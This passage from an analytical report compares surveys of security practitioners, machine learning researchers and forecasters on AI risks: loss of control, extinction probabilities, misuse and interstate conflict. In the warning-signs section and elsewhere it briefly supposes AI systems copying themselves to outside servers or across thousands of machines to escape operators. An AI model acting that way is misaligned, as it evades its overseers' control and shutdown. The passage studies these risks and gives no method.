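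Seventeen respondents gave their 10, 50 and 90 percent years in an impossible order, such as putting the 90 percent year before the 50 percent year, and two more gave all three in reverse. IST flipped the order for those two and kept only the best guess from the other seventeen. Since about one in six respondents made such a mistake, small differences between the survey's probabilities probably don't mean much.

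Opinion may also have changed while the survey was open. Several respondents wrote that their own forecasts had become shorter over recent months.

### Warning signs and regaining control

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident that they would and 39 percent sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. The question was about the arrival of AGI, whereas Shanahan and Reiner say in the report's foreword that experts disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The two are different, because people might see AGI coming from steady improvements on tests and still have no warning that a particular system was about to escape.

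In their written answers, respondents were more worried about what would happen after a warning. Many noted that the government has no framework for deciding how to respond to a sign of danger. For example, if an intelligence agency learned that a company's model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, officials would have to decide who should investigate, whether anyone could order the company to shut the model down, and how strong the evidence must be. One respondent expected signals but asked whether people would be "sufficiently prepared for the larger event".

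IST asked only its 42 cybersecurity respondents whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought regaining control might be impossible. The largest group, 48 percent, said it "depends entirely on implementation". The published shares add up to 102 percent.

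The most common answer is reasonable. Regaining control may take minutes if a system runs on one company's computers and the company can cut the power, but if the system has copied itself to thousands of machines in several countries, the operators may not be able to find every copy. The 48 percent may therefore include people who are optimistic about well-designed systems but pessimistic about the ones companies actually deploy.

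### Respondents who reject the idea of AGI

Several respondents objected to organising policy around AGI. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the government can improve its national security capabilities without deciding how likely AGI is. For example, an agency choosing software to detect intrusions needs to know whether it catches them, however likely AGI is.

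Some also distrusted the companies that use the term, arguing that AI firms have an incentive to define AGI in ways that create hype and attract investment. If companies can change the definition, two officials who both expect AGI by 2032 may expect very different things. IST reduced this problem by giving its own definition, but "human-level in all domains" still doesn't specify whether physical work counts or which humans are the standard.

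People can reject AGI as a concept and still consider AI unsafe. One respondent wrote that people are vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. An unreliable system can do great harm if people trust it with important decisions. At the other extreme, another respondent considered a breakthrough towards AGI inevitable and expected ASI to follow quickly as companies build ever larger systems.

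### Speed, autonomy and safeguards

When IST asked how to balance fast AI development against safety, respondents were almost evenly divided:

| Preference | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean towards speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean towards safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

In total, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. That is a difference of about three people, which is weak evidence for the foreword's claim that respondents lean towards caution. Better evidence is that six times as many people chose the strongest pro-safety option as the strongest pro-speed one.

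Three things may explain why these answers seem relaxed when 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. The 61 percent finding covers only half the sample. A respondent could find the risk unacceptable but doubt that slowing American companies would reduce it, if Chinese companies would catch up. And "balanced" is an easy answer to choose, because people who want very different policies can all describe them that way.

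Preferences were clearer when IST asked which kind of AI developers should prioritise:

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | 22% | 28% |
| **High autonomy** | 28% | 10% |

Many respondents are comfortable with autonomy or generality separately, but few want to prioritise both in one system. A program that finds and fixes software flaws by itself is autonomous but narrow, while an assistant that answers an analyst's questions on any subject is general but waits for instructions. An AI agent that can pursue almost any goal without supervision combines the two. Leading AI companies are building such agents, although they are the kind of system most likely to be hard to control.

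IST also asked respondents to rate the effectiveness of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe on a five-point scale. Testing and evaluating models ranked first and technical safeguards second, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two different sets of figures. In the summary of their policy chapter, 79 percent have confidence in testing and 74 percent in technical safeguards. In the detailed finding, 74 percent rate testing at four or five, and 69 percent rate technical safeguards that highly.

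The figures may differ because the summary leaves out people who answered "unsure". If about 6 percent were unsure about testing, 74 percent of all respondents would be 79 percent of those with an opinion. A similar share of unsure answers would explain the gap for technical safeguards. The summary also gives 71 percent for operational governance, meaning the rules and procedures for using AI systems. If that figure also leaves out the 12 percent who were unsure, the share of all respondents would be about 62 percent.

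International coordination came last, at 44 percent in the summary, with answers spread across the whole scale. So respondents put most faith in measures that a company or agency can take by itself. Their first choice was testing, but many of them also complained that the government can't independently test the most advanced models.

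## What do machine learning researchers say about the same threats?

Machine learning researchers worry more about people using AI to deceive or harm others than about AI escaping control. Yet the typical researcher surveyed puts the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at about 5 percent. Pollsters have seldom asked them whether AI makes war between states more likely, so their views on that threat are largely unknown.

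### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, two years after the survey.

All the respondents had recently published in one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 15 percent took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the team offered $50 to encourage people with no special interest in the subject to respond.

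Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. This kept the survey short and let the team test how much wording affected the answers by asking about the same thing in several ways.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

Each respondent who reached this part of the survey received one of three questions. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time limit:

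| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the first question was 16.2 percent. The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers.

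The second question should have produced the lowest answers, or at least no higher ones than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Instead, its median was twice that of the first. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a slight shift in opinion can double the median. The share answering 10 percent or more differed by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance, since different people answered each question.

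In a broader question that nearly all respondents answered, Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

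About 68 percent of the machine learning researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

The 5 percent covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. AI Impacts accepts that we can't tell how much of the probability belongs to each. Some respondents commented on disasters other than extinction.

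Researchers can also take the risk seriously while thinking that other people misunderstand it. In the same survey, 55 percent said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, but 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

### Concern about particular scenarios

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These five came first:

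| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its developers set its goals incorrectly. In the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce the human role in making decisions. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and these two came seventh and tenth. Still, more than 30 percent of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

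This ranking doesn't show which scenarios researchers consider most harmful. A researcher may be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already everywhere, and less concerned about an AI system with the wrong goals because it seems unlikely, even if they believe such a system would be far worse. Grace and colleagues say they can't separate concern about how likely a scenario is from concern about how harmful it would be.

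None of the eleven scenarios was a war between states. Researchers who feared AI would start one could only add it under "other", which 115 people used.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) let researchers answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The team sampled researchers with papers in four AI categories of an online research archive, including social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

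The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, and one answer could fall into as many as three. The most common categories are in this table, along with those closest to loss of control and conflict between states:

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm | 10.6% |
| "Misuse" | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
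| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | AI driving international competition or conflict | 0.2% |

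The UCL team uses "malicious use" for what security surveys usually call misuse. The team's "misuse" category mostly covers people using AI badly, although some answers in it mention "the wrong hands". The geopolitics figure represents about seven people.

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 percent of researchers put existential risk first. They conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and that public debate gives too much attention to speculative dangers. They want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already trouble the public. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in an article for general readers titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

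This headline goes too far, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction but is certain that deepfakes will disrupt the next election might well write "deepfakes". The 3 percent figure also leaves out most of the people who wrote about alignment, control or disempowerment. Adding those categories gives up to 8.4 percent, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category.

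The results are therefore compatible with those of Grace and colleagues. False information and deliberate harm rank above loss of control in both surveys, and researchers in both are hopeful overall. In the UCL survey, 87 percent said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

Beliefs about future capabilities explain some of the disagreement among researchers. About half of UCL's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, though the team did not define the term. Of those who agreed, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed.

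### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the AI Impacts survey in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk than collect guesses from people who don't have to justify them.

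Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues do not include the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders who campaign on existential risk.

Grace replied that it matters whether AI researchers believe in this risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds several arguments about who answered:

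- About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.
- If the missing 5 percent were all among the least worried, the median would still be 5 percent.
- Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent.

These are good replies to the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. A group of worried people would probably have given very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40 and 60 percent when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first extinction question.

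Dietterich, however, objects to the questions themselves, and his objection would apply even if every AI researcher had answered. His point about assuming advanced AI applies to only one of the four questions on extinction or similar outcomes, and the medians for the other three were just as high. His broader point, that asking for the probability of extinction suggests it is a serious possibility, is harder to dismiss. A respondent who had never thought about it might settle on 5 percent because it sounds small.

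Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues that supports this concern. College graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or more. This makes it unlikely that respondents who wrote 5 percent meant "almost zero", but it doesn't show that they had a settled estimate before they saw the question.

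In the same survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap probably comes at least partly from the wording of the questions.

Machine learning researchers differ in how much they have read about the risks of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave them somewhat higher probabilities. Thinking about the risks may have made these respondents more worried, or they may have thought about the risks more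 because they were already worried.

O'Donovan's team at UCL shares Dietterich's doubts and argues that asking scientists for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts criticises the team's methods and puts its response rate at 4 percent, while the team reports 7.6 percent. The two figures count different people. Of the 99,516 researchers the team invited, 7.6 percent started the survey, 5.3 percent finished it and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' own response rate of 15 percent includes everyone who answered any question, so it is most fairly compared with the 7.6 percent.

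### The MIT Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland compared a much longer list of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, allowing them to revise their ratings between rounds. Many of the study's co-authors were also panellists, and its co-authors include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the first author of IST's practitioner survey. The panel therefore includes people who work on AI policy as well as people who build AI.

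The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel's average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Experts also considered a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures:

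| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The first figure for misalignment is calculated from the reduction that Saeri and colleagues report, and the range for false information is calculated from their statements about all 24 risks.

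Weapons and cyberattacks fall under misuse, because a person has to direct the AI. Loss of control has no category of its own, and the closest is misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and AI systems' ability to spread copies of themselves, but it also covers people misusing powerful models, so we can't read the 21.5 percent as a forecast of losing control. The top two risks are too close to rank with confidence, since the uncertainty range for each is about ten points wide or more.

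All the experts then chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent, disinformation at 22.1 percent and dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent.

Three features of the study make its probabilities look more alarming. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. A cyberattack that stopped a large country's banks from making payments for weeks might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equally severe. They also averaged the experts' probabilities, so a few very high answers could raise the result a lot. And experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well, which could push the numbers up if people specialise in the dangers they take most seriously.

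Estimates for larger disasters are far lower. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, meaning roughly 800 million deaths, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The study's 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one event, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, could belong to several categories.

### War and military AI

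The Delphi list has no item for war between states either. The closest item, "Competitive dynamics", describes companies and governments racing to release AI and neglecting safety, which could happen without armed conflict.

In a 2019 survey published in 2021, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers, among other things, whether they should help armed forces. The 524 respondents, about a fifth of those contacted, had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, especially logistics. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries.

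Researchers still seemed wary of military work five years later. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their spending on AI research, respondents supported military AI much less than AI for healthcare and education. Neither team asked directly about the fear that AI will cause a war, though someone who distrusts the armed forces may well have it.

The 2019 survey also suggests that answers about extinction have varied more than AI Impacts' results imply. Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 survey's median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

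### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since published the results of a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Its summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Some leading researchers now worry about AI that improves itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those in universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves, out of public view. Because the sample is small, the interviews are more useful for the reasons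 researchers gave than for the percentages who held each view.

The Forecasting Research Institute tracks opinion more regularly. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts on what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In the panel's eighth wave, in June 2026, it repeated for the first time a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also covers when panellists expect artificial general intelligence. Repeating such questions can show whether experts become more worried as AI improves, though the questions are mainly about progress and its overall effects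 rather than misuse, war or loss of control.

The panel has had its own dispute over framing. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that panellists had not given probabilities, and compared the question to predicting vote shares in an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent may be nearly certain that the candidate will win. The institute changed the wording of its report.

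In the most recent survey, published in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. Opinion may have changed a great deal since then, but the difference may also reflect the wording, because the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer and asked about all AI progress, including kinds that few people consider dangerous.

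## Where do security experts and machine learning researchers differ, and why?

Security experts and machine learning researchers agree more than the published figures suggest. Both groups rank deliberate misuse and disinformation among their top worries. The practitioners' median of 33 percent for loss of control cannot be compared directly with the researchers' 5 or 10 percent for extinction, because they come from different questions. On the most similar questions, practitioners give lower probabilities for the worst outcomes than AI specialists do. Pollsters have rarely asked researchers about war between states, so the two groups' views on it can hardly be compared.

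### The closest matching questions

| Threat | Security practitioners | Machine learning researchers | Close enough to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026: 72% ranked "adversarial misuse", such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to US national security | Grace and colleagues, October 2023: 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | The order of threats, but not the percentages |
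| Conflict between states | Same survey: 54% said AI will increase the risk of US–China escalation | O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024: 0.2% of answers about the "one thing" that most worries researchers concerned geopolitics | No |
| Loss of control | Same survey: median probability of 33% that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Grace and colleagues, October 2023: median probability of 10% that inability to control AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit | No |
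| Worst outcome | Same survey: a majority put AI-caused human extinction within 50 years below 1% | Grace and colleagues, October 2023: median probability of 5% that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Loosely |

The two misuse items describe much the same danger, but their nearly matching percentages are a coincidence. Practitioners could choose only three threats, while researchers rated each of eleven scenarios separately and could call them all extremely concerning. Someone who was very worried about AI-designed viruses, but slightly more worried about three other threats, would be counted in the researchers' 73 percent but not in the practitioners' 72 percent.

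Comparing top-three shares from two surveys can also mislead if the lists differ in length. When people choose three items from a list of ten, each item is chosen by an average of 30 percent of them. With a list of 24, the average is 12.5 percent. In the MIT Delphi study, 26.8 percent of the panel chose weapons and cyberattacks from a list of 24, which is more than twice the average for that list. The figure doesn't show that the panel worries less about misuse than IST's respondents do.

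Comparing the order of threats is safer. Practitioners put misuse first and disinformation second. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues ranked false information and the manipulation of public opinion above dangerous groups, but those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, answering in their own words, put malicious use above misinformation. The groups therefore broadly agree that the main danger comes from people using AI. IST asked about threats to US national security, which may explain why its respondents put weapons ahead of disinformation. Few people would consider some serious harms, such as a fake video that ruins a teenager's life, to be national security threats.

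The figures on conflict can't be compared because the survey questions were too different. IST asked its respondents directly about escalation, while the UCL team asked for a single worry of any kind, so two groups with identical beliefs could have produced these figures.

### Escape and extinction

The same person could give both the 33 percent estimate for loss of control and the 10 percent estimate for extinction or disempowerment, because the two events differ. People might reverse a loss of control within days, but they could never reverse extinction or disempowerment. The estimates also have different time limits, so someone could consistently think extinction through loss of control is more likely than AI escaping control within ten years, though not more likely than AI ever escaping control.

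Suppose an official sees a 40 percent chance that AI escapes control within ten years, but only a 1 percent chance of permanent disempowerment, because engineers would probably recapture it. Suppose also that a researcher expects today's methods to hold for the next decade and sees only a 5 percent chance of escape in that time, but a 20 percent chance of permanent disempowerment over the coming centuries. The official would look eight times as worried as the researcher on IST's question, while the researcher would look 20 times as worried as the official on the question Grace and colleagues asked.

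The two extinction questions are more alike, and on these the researchers look more worried. But the researchers' question covered twice as long a period and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which could have raised their figure. Practitioners also chose from ranges, and the option "below 1 percent" may have suggested to them that a tiny probability is a reasonable answer. We can't tell from these questions how much the groups disagree, but the answers give no reason to think that practitioners are more worried about extinction than researchers are.

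### What the answer lists leave out

CFR's ranking of escalation risks had only one option about control, and it concerned autonomous weapons. Respondents could not, for example, rank the risk that a company's AI agent would escape and shut down a power grid.

Another of CFR's questions shows the effect more clearly. Brandt and Segal report that job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by AI firms are top concerns. These were three of the four named answers to a question about where slow-moving institutions are most likely to cause instability. The fourth was courts that cannot handle harms from AI. Respondents could also write in their own answer, but people seldom do when the list includes a reasonable one.

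The event on CFR's list closest to loss of control in general was a "serious AI-related accident or security incident with international repercussions". That could mean an AI system escaping its operators' control, but also a trading program crashing several stock markets. CFR asked how such an event would change the world, not how likely it was. An optional question invited respondents to add events missing from the list. Brandt and Segal do not report the answers, which could show how many respondents think of loss of control unprompted.

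IST, by contrast, included humans gradually ceding agency to AI as an answer option, and 39 percent of respondents put it in their top three. Nobody knows how many would have named it unprompted. IST also let respondents say they had no concerns about military AI, an option that CFR's escalation question lacked. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, nobody ranked that option in their top three, so adding it to CFR's question might have made little difference.

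Grace and colleagues asked specifically about extinction and disempowerment, so nearly everyone they surveyed gave a probability for them. The UCL team named no dangers in its question, and only 3.4 percent of answers concerned existential risk. If the practitioners and the researchers had swapped questionnaires, each survey might well have produced much the same main result.

### AI researchers and foreign policy experts in one survey

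CFR's survey could avoid this problem, because AI researchers and IR specialists answered the same questions in the same weeks. According to the questionnaire, its section on respondents' backgrounds "enables breakdowns by expert community and region". But in their two accounts of the results, Brandt and Segal break down the answers only by age, not by profession.

A breakdown of the answers would be informative about conflict between states. CFR asked whether AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more or less likely, and whether AI's current path makes US-China relations more or less stable. The second question is close to IST's question about escalation, and no major survey of machine learning researchers has asked a similar one.

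Any comparison would involve small groups, since only about 65 of the 232 people who gave their background named international relations or security studies, and about 39 named AI or computer science research. Even if both groups were random samples, their answers would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before we could rule out chance. AI researchers who belong to a foreign policy organisation may also think more like diplomats than other AI researchers do. Still, the comparison would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between CFR's younger and older respondents on who will be able to build frontier AI.

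### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI or other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

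Participants went through four stages, in which they revised their forecasts and debated in teams. They also wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for those that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, it scored those for distant years using "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

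The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any case in which fewer than 5,000 people survive. These are the median probabilities that AI causes each:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
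| Extinction | 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' median estimate for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Everyone answered the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

The wider group of experts, which included the specialists in other risks, was also more pessimistic than the superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert across all fields gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, which people have studied for much longer.

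These forecasts also allow a better comparison with IST's practitioners. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and the median answer was between 1 and 5 percent. The tournament's AI specialists gave 5 percent for about the same period, although their question required roughly 800 million deaths. Any event that large would also count in IST's survey, so someone answering both questions should give IST's the higher number. The practitioners' answer was lower, so they seem less pessimistic than the tournament's AI specialists, even though they answered four years later, after AI had progressed much faster than most people expected.

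### What the debate changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months of debate, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, although they had financial reasons to share their best arguments. If people weighed evidence impartially, the two sides should have moved closer together as they learned what the other knew. Karger and colleagues think participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

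They cite the forecasts as evidence for this. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, where a wrong answer could soon embarrass them. This group also overestimated how worried other participants were.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted live conversations about the assumptions behind people's forecasts. Written exchanges between teams didn't bring the groups closer to agreement, but a different kind of debate might.

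Hadshar reports that teams disagreed on several points, including whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. The other side answered that an AI system could use biological or nuclear weapons and might need to succeed only once.

A survey after the tournament helps to show how much of the gap comes from expectations about timing. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070:

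| Probability of extinction | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | About 9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | About 2 |

The first row includes only people who also answered the later survey, so its figures differ from those for the whole tournament. The later questions also defined extinction less precisely. Even so, much of the disagreement disappears when both groups assume AGI will come and consider a longer period. Many superforecasters apparently think AI could be very dangerous, but further in the future.

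The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in a smaller debate between sceptics and people worried about AI in April and May 2023. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also gives their forecasts for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group's median forecast for these harms was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 30 percent. How far apart two groups appear can therefore depend on the outcome and period they are asked about, even when a single organisation writes both questions.

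The forecasting record so far does not show which side to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

The two sides also agreed more about where to direct resources than about how likely the risks are. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent can still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

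### Working with adversaries

If practitioners and researchers do differ, this may be partly because practitioners spend their careers watching hostile governments and groups. They might therefore see AI mainly as a weapon for such adversaries.

IST's results give this explanation only limited support. Practitioners ranked overly fast decisions and autonomous killing above the risk that adversaries' AI would erode US superiority, and the nuclear specialists feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. Researchers who rarely deal with adversaries also consider deliberate harm one of the main dangers.

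The effect may be stronger for biological weapons. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins finds more agreement there about the risk from AI among security practitioners than among biologists and model builders.

Another possibility is that some people are more pessimistic in general. In the tournament, participants who assigned higher probabilities to AI disasters also tended to assign higher probabilities to pandemics and nuclear war. If people who go into security work are unusually alert to danger, a survey could show a difference between professions that has little to do with AI.

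### Technical knowledge

Foreign policy experts know less about AI than about their own field. In CFR's survey, respondents rated their familiarity with each subject from 1 (limited) to 5 (deep expertise):

| Self-rating | AI technical developments | International relations or global governance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 39% | 73% |
| 3 | 34% | 20% |
| 1 or 2 | 27% | 7% |

The 39 percent probably includes most of the AI researchers in the sample. If all of them rated themselves 4 or 5, just over a quarter of the other respondents did so too. Self-ratings are also a rough measure, since a lawyer who uses a chatbot every day and an engineer who trains models may both choose 4. According to Brandt and Segal, 55 percent of respondents use large language models daily at work, which doesn't necessarily teach them how the models fail.

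Knowing little about AI could make people either more or less worried. They may believe companies' boasts about what it can do, or may dismiss it as a toy. IST's respondents complained that their colleagues made both errors.

People with deep technical knowledge also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Since both have technical expertise, technical knowledge is a poor explanation for differences in estimates of the probability of catastrophe, though it may matter more for practical questions, such as which cyberattacks current AI can carry out.

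IST's practitioners are also familiar with AI. Most work on it in their jobs and use AI tools at least several times a week. A survey of officials who never deal with AI would better test whether unfamiliarity with it explains the difference.

### Who chooses to answer

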